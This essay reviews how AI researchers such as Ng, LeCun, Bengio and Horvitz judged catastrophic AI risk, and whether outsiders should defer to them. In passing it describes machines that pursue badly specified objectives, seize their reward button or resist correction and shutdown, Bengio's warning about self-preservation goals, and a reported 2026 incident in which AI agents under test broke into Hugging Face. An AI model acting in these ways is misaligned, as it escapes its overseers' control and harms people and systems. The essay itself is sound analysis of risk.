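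John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books and thought the danger was unreal rather than distant. He argued that a machine could set out to destroy us only if it had real malicious motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers merely behave as if they had a psychology. But he also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human in sight. An unconscious machine could therefore kill people because of its instructions, and those instructions could be careless rather than murderous. Bostrom had defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, so his argument could hold even if Searle was right that computers have no real motives.

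Russell answered Brooks and others that his main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but machines' ability to make good decisions, where "good" means whatever the designer's objective rewards. If a machine controls *n* quantities and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a machine that runs a factory to maximise output will stop cleaning the waste water if cleaning uses any power that could go into production, because its objective doesn't include the health of people downstream.

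### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a reply to Musk and Hawking in December 2014. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces its main points. Etzioni argued that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to make its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass fourth-grade science tests, and that unjustified fear might lead people to constrain a technology that could save lives.

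The distinction is sound and resembles the tool argument that McCarthy and a few later researchers had made. Neither is a reason to worry less about machines that people choose to make autonomous, such as the file-deleting software agents that Etzioni had warned about in 1994.

Etzioni kept his view, and in 2016 he ran his own survey of AI researchers and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that Etzioni had not even addressed why Bostrom's book was influential.

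### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous of these remarks. At a conference in San Francisco in January 2015, he called talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence a "distraction" from serious issues (McMillan, 2015, *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*). He had unemployment in mind. A month later he made the comparison with Mars in an interview with the news site Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

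In the interview, Ng made his argument by comparing the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars. He imagined that in hundreds of years people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, and that somebody might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but said this was so far away that he did not know how to do useful work on it. The short version, that worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, sounds like ridicule. It dates from a later talk, in March 2016, which Fortune (2016) reported.

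Ng cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far off. Programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. The comparison shows that the programs of 2015 learned inefficiently, but an inefficient learner may still catch up with enough data and computing power.

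Like Brooks, Ng was talking about evil and sentience rather than badly specified goals. But his point about productive work would also apply to those goals, so it is a better argument than the joke suggests.

Michael Littman, who had told Kruel that the risk of extinction was tiny, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In January 2015 he wrote on the website Live Science that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people is "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, summarises his argument from the limits of computing. Some problems that intelligence involves are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the problems grow, so faster chips may bring only small gains. This is a serious objection to runaway self-improvement, but a machine with the wrong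 goal could be dangerous without improving itself in this way.

Yoshua Bengio also stressed how primitive AI was. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview for MIT Technology Review, he said machine learning systems improve only in specialised ways, and very slowly, by going through millions of examples. He had once thought the field should call itself artificial stupidity. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about machines taking over. But he answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether people should think now about the eventual consequences of AI.

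### Researchers who discussed badly specified goals

A few reassuring researchers did address Russell's problem. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the then president and a former president of the AAAI, compared it to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. They asked whether a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible would drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. They also attributed fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence to the possibility that people would fail to instruct a machine correctly. They thus treated the danger as a problem for engineers, not as a confusion about consciousness. In an interview quoted in The Week's *Bill Gates*, Horvitz said of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", and explained that people would be very proactive in how they used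 AI systems.

Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, took a similar position in January 2015. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Yet in the same interview he endorsed research on a smaller version of Russell's problem: making sure that systems with high-level goals don't achieve them in some dramatically unexpected way. He thought superintelligence itself was a question for "a few people", who might study it as theoretical physicists study a cosmic cataclysm.

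Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued in a half-joking Facebook post that ordinary engineering would prevent a catastrophe. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post in full. A robot takeover, LeCun wrote, would require many stupid mistakes and no regard for safety, as would building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He added that if somebody did build a malevolent general AI, other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because the general one would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser ignored the idea of a narrow AI as a joke and answered the first argument by saying that he knew of nobody worried about malevolence.

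LeCun later replied to that objection in a debate with Russell and Bengio. The French site Parlons Futur quotes him as saying that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This is the most direct answer any of the doubters gave. Engineers do test and correct machines, and nobody would knowingly put Russell's factory in charge of a river, but a bad objective may look sensible beforehand, as the textbook's order to minimise human suffering does. LeCun also assumed that somebody would have invented adequate safeguards by the time such machines were built, when the dispute was about whether anyone should start working on them.

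### The case for waiting

The doubters' best points fit together into an argument that none of them stated in full:

1. Human-level AI is decades or centuries away and will probably work very differently from today's systems.
2. Nobody can design or test safeguards for a machine whose design is unknown.
3. Public alarm does harm now.
4. So researchers should work on present problems and return to this one when they know more.

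Someone can hold this view and still accept everything Russell said about objectives. Several researchers gave evidence for the third premise. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio complained that fear-mongering might drive away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed it might attack researchers. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Etzioni feared restrictions on useful research, and Ng thought the subject drew attention away from workers who would lose their jobs.

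These harms are reasons to avoid sensational headlines, but a small research programme need not produce any. The case for one therefore depends largely on whether it could have achieved anything in 2015.

MIRI's reply to Brooks and Searle gives two reasons to start safety research early. The date is uncertain, so advanced AI could arrive sooner than most people expect, and making a machine reliable may take longer than making it work. It would be little comfort that general AI was 200 years away if safe general AI was 250 years away. If the safety research needs thirty years, and researchers recognise the right design only ten years before somebody builds it, those who wait for the design will finish twenty years too late.

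Russell gave a historical example of how short a warning can be. The physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently declared that nobody would ever find a practical way to extract atomic energy, and less than twenty-four hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Brooks's example of aircraft, which took a century to land on a branch, suggests that the warning can also be long. Neither example shows which kind of problem AI is.

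The reply also assumes that early research is useful. If all thirty years of research require the finished design, starting sooner gains nothing. MIRI's counterexample was cryptography, where researchers had made progress on codes that would resist quantum computers before anyone had built a large one. So people can sometimes prepare for a machine that doesn't exist, but cryptographers had a mathematical theory of what a quantum computer could do, and AI researchers had nothing comparable for superintelligence. Still, some of the research questions did not depend on the design. McCarthy had noticed in 1972 that a machine might seize its own reward button, and MIRI's work on the off switch concerned any machine that pursues a goal.

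The first premise, that nobody could know what advanced AI would look like, has not held up well. In 2023 Bengio wrote that the latest chatbots probably had no fundamentally new design, just more computing power, longer training and more or better data. They rely on attention, a technique his laboratory had started working on almost a decade earlier. So some of the researchers who said this were building an important part of advanced AI at about the same time. They could not have known that, and a safety researcher in 2015 would not necessarily have picked the right technique to study.

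### Researchers who were worried

Articles about the dismissals often implied that no one who built AI was concerned. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) said that "genuine A.I. researchers" did not worry about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, complained that such articles kept quoting the same few people, such as Ng and LeCun. His May 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent researchers who were concerned.

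Russell was the clearest case. He had written that a capable machine with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems", and that control would become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion research. He also said that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the issue was serious. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but his account suggests that public remarks may not reflect what researchers thought privately.

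Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had ended his doctoral dissertation by saying that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might prevent disaster. He expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and the risks to start to matter in practice after that. DeepMind's founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014.

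David McAllester, who had led the AAAI panel's subgroup on control, was more explicit about the danger than Fortnow's account of him. Alexander quotes a newspaper article in which McAllester calls self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his blog, McAllester wrote that it seemed prudent to consider how to make AI friendly, since nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, and useful for testing ideas about controlling the later ones.

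### Testing Alexander's list

Alexander's list is also selective. He included researchers who had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", so people who expected superhuman machines but didn't fear them could qualify. Hans Moravec qualified although he welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision, expected superhuman AI perhaps within twenty to thirty years, but declined to offer much opinion on whether it would be good. Marcus Hutter argued that an explosion in computing speed need not bring an explosion in intelligence.

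Of the ten living researchers, about six had plainly warned of serious danger: Russell, Legg, McAllester, Omohundro, Richard Sutton and Murray Shanahan. Alexander's evidence for Shanahan was a publisher's description of a forthcoming book. Sutton said that "superintelligent slaves" would become "superintelligent adversaries", much as Wiener had argued in 1960. But Sutton also thought ordinary people would inevitably become less important.

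The other two names were Turing and Good. Alexander quoted Turing's prediction that machines would take control but attributed it to the wrong talk. Turing had been cheerful about the prospect. Alexander quoted Good's sentence about the last invention but left out its condition that the machine be docile, which would have supported Alexander's case.

Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help, and both organisations wanted researchers to appear concerned. His list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common worry was. Even Conn (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *The AI Wars*, said that at the start of 2015 few AI researchers were worried about safety.

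Alexander concluded that the two camps hardly disagreed, because both thought that a few bright people should start on the preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. As evidence, he quoted LeCun as saying that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very distant. He also quoted Horvitz as saying that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. He left out Horvitz's flat statement that people would not lose control, but Horvitz's two remarks are compatible if he expected the effort to succeed.

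The description fits LeCun, Horvitz, Selman and Bengio fairly well, but not Searle, who thought there was nothing to study, or Brooks, who called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". Ng was somewhere in between, telling his audience in 2016 that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

### Hype and reputation

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, tried to explain this reluctance in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Karnofsky had made the same assumption from outside the field. After ten years inside it, Krueger believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment,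 so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, although in his experience many researchers did not know the arguments either.

Krueger's account comes from one side, since he was urging people to take the risk of extinction seriously and his explanation makes the doubters look bad. But people on the other side remembered the same history. LeCun's complaint about hype was about what earlier promises had done to the field, and Bengio told Knight that AI had been a disappointment "for so many years". Conitzer and Russell gave much the same explanation in the AAAI's 2025 report. The explanation would account for researchers' silence about the danger, but it has no bearing on whether the danger was real.

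Writers worried about AI risk sometimes explained doubts away too readily. Muehlhauser (2015) labelled six entries "malevolence confusion" in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, an index of replies to critics. The label fits Ng's and Brooks's remarks about evil machines, but it doesn't answer Ng's point about productive work. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposed ways to reduce those doubts among AI researchers. This treats doubt as a problem to be fixed, which makes sense only if the doubters are wrong.

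### Who changed their minds

Bengio changed his position most. A doctoral student in his laboratory wrote in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a discussion from 2016, that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had already shifted their positions on the issue. Bengio's larger change came in 2023, and he described it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

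He recalled accepting the field's common arguments. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and safety mechanisms for unknown systems seemed difficult to design. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before its 2019 publication and understood the argument about misaligned goals, but he thought it would matter only in the distant future and went on with his work. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed by how well it used language. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

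Bengio's view changed mainly because his forecast did. Without the long delay he had expected, he no longer had a reason to leave the problem for later. He did not say that he had found a flaw in an earlier refutation of Russell. He also suspected a less respectable cause for his earlier neglect. People want to believe that their work does good, he wrote, so it is painful to consider that it might be destructive. He admitted that he had avoided the question. He had little to gain by admitting this, although someone who has changed sides may judge his old self too harshly.

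By May 2026, Yoshua Bengio was warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI.

LeCun did not follow them. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that the performance of large language models had surprised him, but he did not think that making them bigger would produce human intelligence. In 2023 he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". His reason, quoted in Digital Trends, was that the fear of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines".

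## Considered verdict or scattered opinion

By 2015 AI researchers had been giving opinions on the danger for more than fifty years, in journals, at conferences, in polls and in the press. Whether outsiders should have deferred to those opinions depends on whether together they formed a considered verdict. For each case, the first four columns of the table below show whether anyone was responsible for the question of AI catastrophe, and the last four show how close anyone came to a considered verdict on it. For polls, the entries describe the respondents.

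| Case | Job | Venue | Credit | Continuity | Explicit question | Best arguments examined | Reasons published | Represented the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing and Good, 1951–1982 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Wiener and Samuel, 1960 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Lake Como conference, 1972 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
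| Michie's poll, 1972 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook, 1995–2010 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Computer and machine ethics, to 2014 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| AAAI panel, 2008–2009 | Briefly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Mostly |
| Small institutes, 2000–2014 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
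| Polls and interviews, 2009–2013 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Public remarks, 2014–2015 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

Several entries are debatable. Samuel, for example, replied to Wiener directly, so he arguably examined the best arguments. But changing an entry or two would not alter the main pattern, which is that nobody who clearly represented AI researchers also published their reasons. The AAAI panel came closest to representing the field, and its interim report contained no argument. Samuel and the doubters of 2014 and 2015 published arguments but spoke only for themselves.

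### A considered rejection

One can still argue that AI researchers considered the danger and rejected it. Samuel in 1960, the Lake Como group in 1972 and the AAAI panel in 2009 all looked at whether machines might escape control, and none of them saw a reason to act. They reached similar conclusions over half a century, while working with very different machines. They were also well informed. Samuel had built a learning program that beat him, and McCarthy had worked out for himself how a machine might seize control of its reward button.

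Samuel also had some reason to distrust Wiener's predictions of harm, because Wiener had misjudged what computers would do. In 1981, Samuel pointed out that computers mainly stored and processed information, which Wiener had thought in 1952 they could not do, and that the automatic factory Wiener expected still did not fully exist.

However, the three cases agree less than they seem to. Samuel thought a machine could not do anything until people showed it how, while McCarthy expected machines to surpass people in every way. The Lake Como group said only that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and did not reject the danger.

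Some of the AAAI panel's leaders were also less certain than its report suggested. Somebody later asked McAllester, who had led the subgroup on control, whether the panel had shared the rationale it promised. He answered that many members had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about. When an interviewer asked Horvitz whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous, he said he did not and that he had mixed feelings.

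### Scattered opinion

The main reason to call these opinions scattered is that they built so little on one another. Researchers who take a question seriously normally keep track of the arguments for their own answer. But McCarthy made his best points in a private letter, and in 2009 Horvitz and Selman mentioned neither Samuel nor McCarthy, who had both offered reasons for the calm that the panel reported.

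The later debate also consisted largely of individual exchanges. Muehlhauser's 2015 index of replies to critics included only replies that addressed a specific critic in some detail. Several of the critics were not AI researchers. Searle was a philosopher, Steven Pinker a cognitive scientist, Michael Shermer a science writer and Edward Moore Geist a specialist in nuclear security.

It is also doubtful how much of this opinion drew on expertise in AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, studied the dispute over whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. They found that it depends on three questions that technical knowledge does not settle:

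- whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether people could recognise it
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or level off

They mention that Hinton attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". They want a broader idea of who counts as an expert.

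This describes much of the record well. Samuel's refutation relied on a view of the human will, and Brooks's forecast of centuries relied on a comparison with aircraft. But AI researchers have special knowledge of some parts of the problem, such as how reliably a trained system follows its instructions. Being scattered also did not make their opinions worthless.

### Ownership by small groups

Alternatively, the question belonged to the handful of institutes that studied it from 2000 onwards. They do better than anyone else in the table on both yardsticks, and clearly fail only at representing AI researchers. On this view, a worried outsider in 2014 was deferring to the alarm of the people who had studied the danger most, rather than overriding the experts.

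Those people were few and self-selected, and they may have mistaken their own influence for independent support. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys for his forecasts of human-level AI. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming singularity was so common in the AI community at the time that it probably shaped the answers. Most respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll also came from the pollsters' own conferences. These biases weaken the forecasts but not the argument that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, which anyone can check without a survey.

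People who trust their own judgement on AI risk also can't claim both that the question was orphaned and that the institutes' staff were experts on it, because expert staff would mean somebody had studied it. If the staff were not experts, their alarm was no more an expert verdict than the AI researchers' calm was.

### A judgement about timing

Much of the reassurance may have meant only that the danger was far away, not that it would never come. McCarthy thought policy could wait, Ng did not know how to do useful work on such a distant problem, and Selman remembered little sense of urgency on the AAAI panel.

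In a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, Scott Alexander says that the sceptics of AI risk in 2015 kept making two points: that human-level AI was still far off, and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. He agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the worried camp did too.

A judgement about timing holds only as long as the forecast behind it, and by January 2015 Selman no longer expected slow progress. He reported that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, though they had "no consensus on what should be done".

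Some researchers rejected the danger outright. Hayes put the probability of extinction at zero, and the AAAI panel wrote of "low likelihood" in its interim report. But most of the reassuring remarks can be read as judgements about timing that individuals made separately.

### What silence is worth

An invented example shows why the choice of reading matters. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious, and then learn that the relevant researchers have said almost nothing about it. If studying the risk is nobody's job, they would probably be silent either way. Say that silence is 90% likely if the risk is not serious and 80% likely if it is.

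Of 1,000 risks like this one, 200 would be serious. Researchers would be silent about 160 of those and 720 of the other 800. That makes 880 silences, and 160 of them, or about 18%, concern a serious risk. So the silence lowers your estimate only from 20% to 18%.

A real inquiry would tell you much more. Suppose it would dismiss 90% of the risks that are not serious, but only 20% of those that are. It would then dismiss 720 of the harmless risks and 40 of the serious ones. Only 40 of these 760 dismissals, or about 5%, would be mistakes. The calculation works the same way for other kinds of evidence:

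| What you learn | How likely if the risk is serious | How likely if it is not | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are silent | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| A real inquiry dismisses the risk | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| A weaker inquiry dismisses the risk | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Researchers call it too early to act | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| A small, self-selected group is alarmed | 95% | 80% | 23% |

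Evidence should change our estimate of a risk only if we would be more likely to see it when the risk is serious than when it is harmless, or the reverse. Researchers may say it is too early to act on serious risks just as often as on harmless ones, in which case we can't learn how serious a risk is from their saying so. The alarm of people who joined an institute because they were already worried is weak evidence for the same reason. The AAAI panel's members were able people who spent months on their task, but it probably counts as the weaker kind of inquiry because nobody can check whether they answered the best arguments.

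An inquiry could also have supported the worried side. With the same invented numbers, a real inquiry that did not dismiss the risk would have raised the estimate from 20% to 67%. Because there was no such inquiry, both sides lacked the evidence that would have helped them most.

Someone who wants to defer to the silent researchers should dispute the 80% figure. If the researchers would have noticed a serious danger without being asked to look, their silence might be only 40% likely when the risk is serious, and it would then lower the estimate to 10%. For AI, 80% seems more realistic, because many researchers did not know the arguments, and those who did had reason to fear that discussing them would make the field look foolish.

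### Twenty-five opinions or two

The AAAI panel had 25 members, and 25 sceptics should count for much more than one if they make their mistakes independently. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, and the average of 100 independent guesses typically has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. But people who share their reasons also share their mistakes, which don't cancel out when their opinions are combined.

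Suppose that *n* people are equally reliable, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their opinions is then as reliable as the average of this many independent opinions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 25 people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 25 divided by 13, or about two. Adding more people with the same correlation hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, so a thousand researchers would still count as about two.

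If each independent dismissal halved the odds that a risk is serious, two would reduce a 20% chance to about 6%, and twenty-five would reduce it to less than one in a hundred million.

Nobody has measured the correlation for the panel, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But the panel's members had trained in the same field, remembered the same disappointments and mostly expected slow progress, so if that forecast was wrong, most of them would be wrong together. Their months of discussion probably brought their opinions closer still, but may also have corrected some mistakes. The formula also applies to the worried members of the institutes, who had influenced one another for fifteen years.

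### Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, who was working on the risk of biological catastrophes, argued in 2017 that your own opinion deserves hardly any weight. In virtually all cases, he wrote, you should believe what the balance of opinion suggests among people at least as well placed to judge as you are. Your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one of your equals.

Lewis's main argument starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows nothing else should settle on 60%, because neither of them is more likely to be right. Adam knows everything the onlooker knows, so he should settle on 60% too. If he stays closer to 80%, he is favouring an opinion just because it is his. When the other person is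 an expert, Lewis thinks you should move most or all of the way towards their view, as you would if your sundial disagreed with an atomic clock.

Lewis wanted people to keep thinking for themselves. While acting on 60%, Adam should still tell others that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak to him, because if everyone reports only the averaged figure, later listeners will count the same opinion several times.

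Averaging can go badly wrong when people have different evidence, as Lewis acknowledged with an example from Hal Finney. Two coins have both landed heads, and two people have each seen one of them. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads, so the average is 50%. But someone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so each can work out that the other saw heads and that the chance is really 100%. They can do this only because they know how the other person arrived at the number, so a panel's reasons can be more useful to an outsider than its conclusion.

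Lewis also discussed something very like an orphaned question. Sometimes no body of experts covers an important topic, and an outsider can become the best-informed person on it with surprisingly little effort. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine alone. He warned that somebody in a neighbouring field may still know more than you. If nobody does, he suggested asking whether many reasonable people would agree with you if they looked into it.

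### Whether sceptical AI researchers still deserve weight

A reader named John soon challenged Lewis's view, using AI as a test case. He said the arguments he had heard from AI researchers were very weak, and proposed to stop treating those researchers as his equals on the subject. Lewis objected that anyone could do this. A crank who thinks he has refuted a basic theorem could conclude that mathematicians are all fools because they disagree with him. Lewis was willing to move towards the sceptical researchers' view even if their reasons looked poor, because following experts usually works better than following non-experts. But he admitted that it was tricky to say who was an expert on AI risk.

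John replied that mistakes are evidence about the person who makes them. If an equally clever person denied something obvious, you would trust them less on the next question, so he asked why you shouldn't also trust them less on this one. Lewis answered that such cases are extremely rare and don't include contentious subjects. He seems right, because the argument for AI catastrophe is not obvious enough for rejecting it to show bad judgement.

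Another critic, Michael, thought it would be simpler to ask people for their reasons. If Beatrice turns out to be a tree expert who has left her glasses at home and can't see the leaves, you have learned more than you could from her percentage. Carl Shulman also thought you often have to look into a debate before you can tell who is an expert in it. His example was the dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics, where the physicists on each side say their main arguments are public and they are not holding back any obscure ones. Karnofsky had made the same kind of check when he looked for AI researchers' hidden counterarguments and concluded there were none.

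These replies suggest a way to discount the researchers' scepticism without breaking Lewis's rule against demoting people because they disagree with you. An outsider doesn't have to decide whether a danger is real to check whether researchers had the job of studying it, knew the main arguments and published their reasons. On that evidence, AI researchers before 2015 were experts on how AI systems worked but not on what would happen if those systems surpassed people. Lewis gave a similar example, which he got from the engineer Eric Drexler. Astronomers who thought space travel impossible were right about how much acceleration it would take but were not experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it.

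The researchers' scepticism still deserves some weight because, like an astronomer doubting rockets, they were better informed than most people. Nor were the worried outsiders necessarily good judges in general. Lewis conceded that the community around Less Wrong had one big success, on AI, but thought its record against experts was otherwise poor.

Another reply to John was that there was little disagreement to resolve. This critic cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers and argued that the researchers and the worried outsiders gave fairly similar probabilities, but that the researchers were more inclined to ignore anything less than about 10% likely. If so, the dispute was mostly about how probable a catastrophe has to be before people should act, and deference on the probability would not settle that.

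### How low a probability people can ignore

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre on existential risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms already follow this rule, accepting many false alarms because missing one heart attack is so much worse.

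Price compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, he thought the standard should be at least as strict as in commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, even the 5% risk left after the real inquiry in the invented example would be about 500,000 times too high.

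So an outsider could defer completely to a sceptical inquiry and still want people to work on the danger. Price accepted that leading researchers were on both sides. But he put the burden of proof on those who would set the danger aside, and asked whether they had realistically considered that they might be wrong.

The aviation figure is of limited use. Airlines can measure their accident rate because they fly tens of millions of times a year, but nobody could show that the risk of extinction from a new technology is below one in 10 million. If every danger that fails this test deserves attention, people still have to choose among a great many. To choose, they need to know how likely each one is and whether work on it would achieve anything, which was Ng's objection. Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who says a 5% risk of extinction is too small to matter, but it gives no reason to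 think the risk is 5%.

Price also pointed out a difference between the two cases. NASA had people responsible for weighing the engineers' warnings, although they did it badly. In October 2023, more than eight years after the Puerto Rico conference, he wrote that no institution yet had that responsibility for AI.

### What later events can settle

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR reported the following month. Several prominent researchers who were once relaxed about the danger are now alarmed. Later events like these bear on whether the early sceptics were right, but not on how carefully they judged the danger at the time, just as a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the doctor examined the patient.

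The same is true of successful warnings. Some dangers the Lake Como group listed in 1972 have since appeared, including cut-throat competition in AI and programs that nobody fully understands. But Powell points out that these dangers arose from neural networks, which the group had not considered, so she doubts that the group's technical expertise explains its success.

Later events can fairly test the forecasts behind a judgement. Rapid progress means people should no longer rely on reassurances based on an expectation of slow progress, but it does not show that this expectation was unreasonable in 2009, when many researchers found the pace disappointing. Another fifty years without a catastrophe would not make up for the argument missing from the AAAI panel's report. Bengio's present alarm deserves the same scrutiny as his earlier calm, and critics can check his reasons because he has published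 them.
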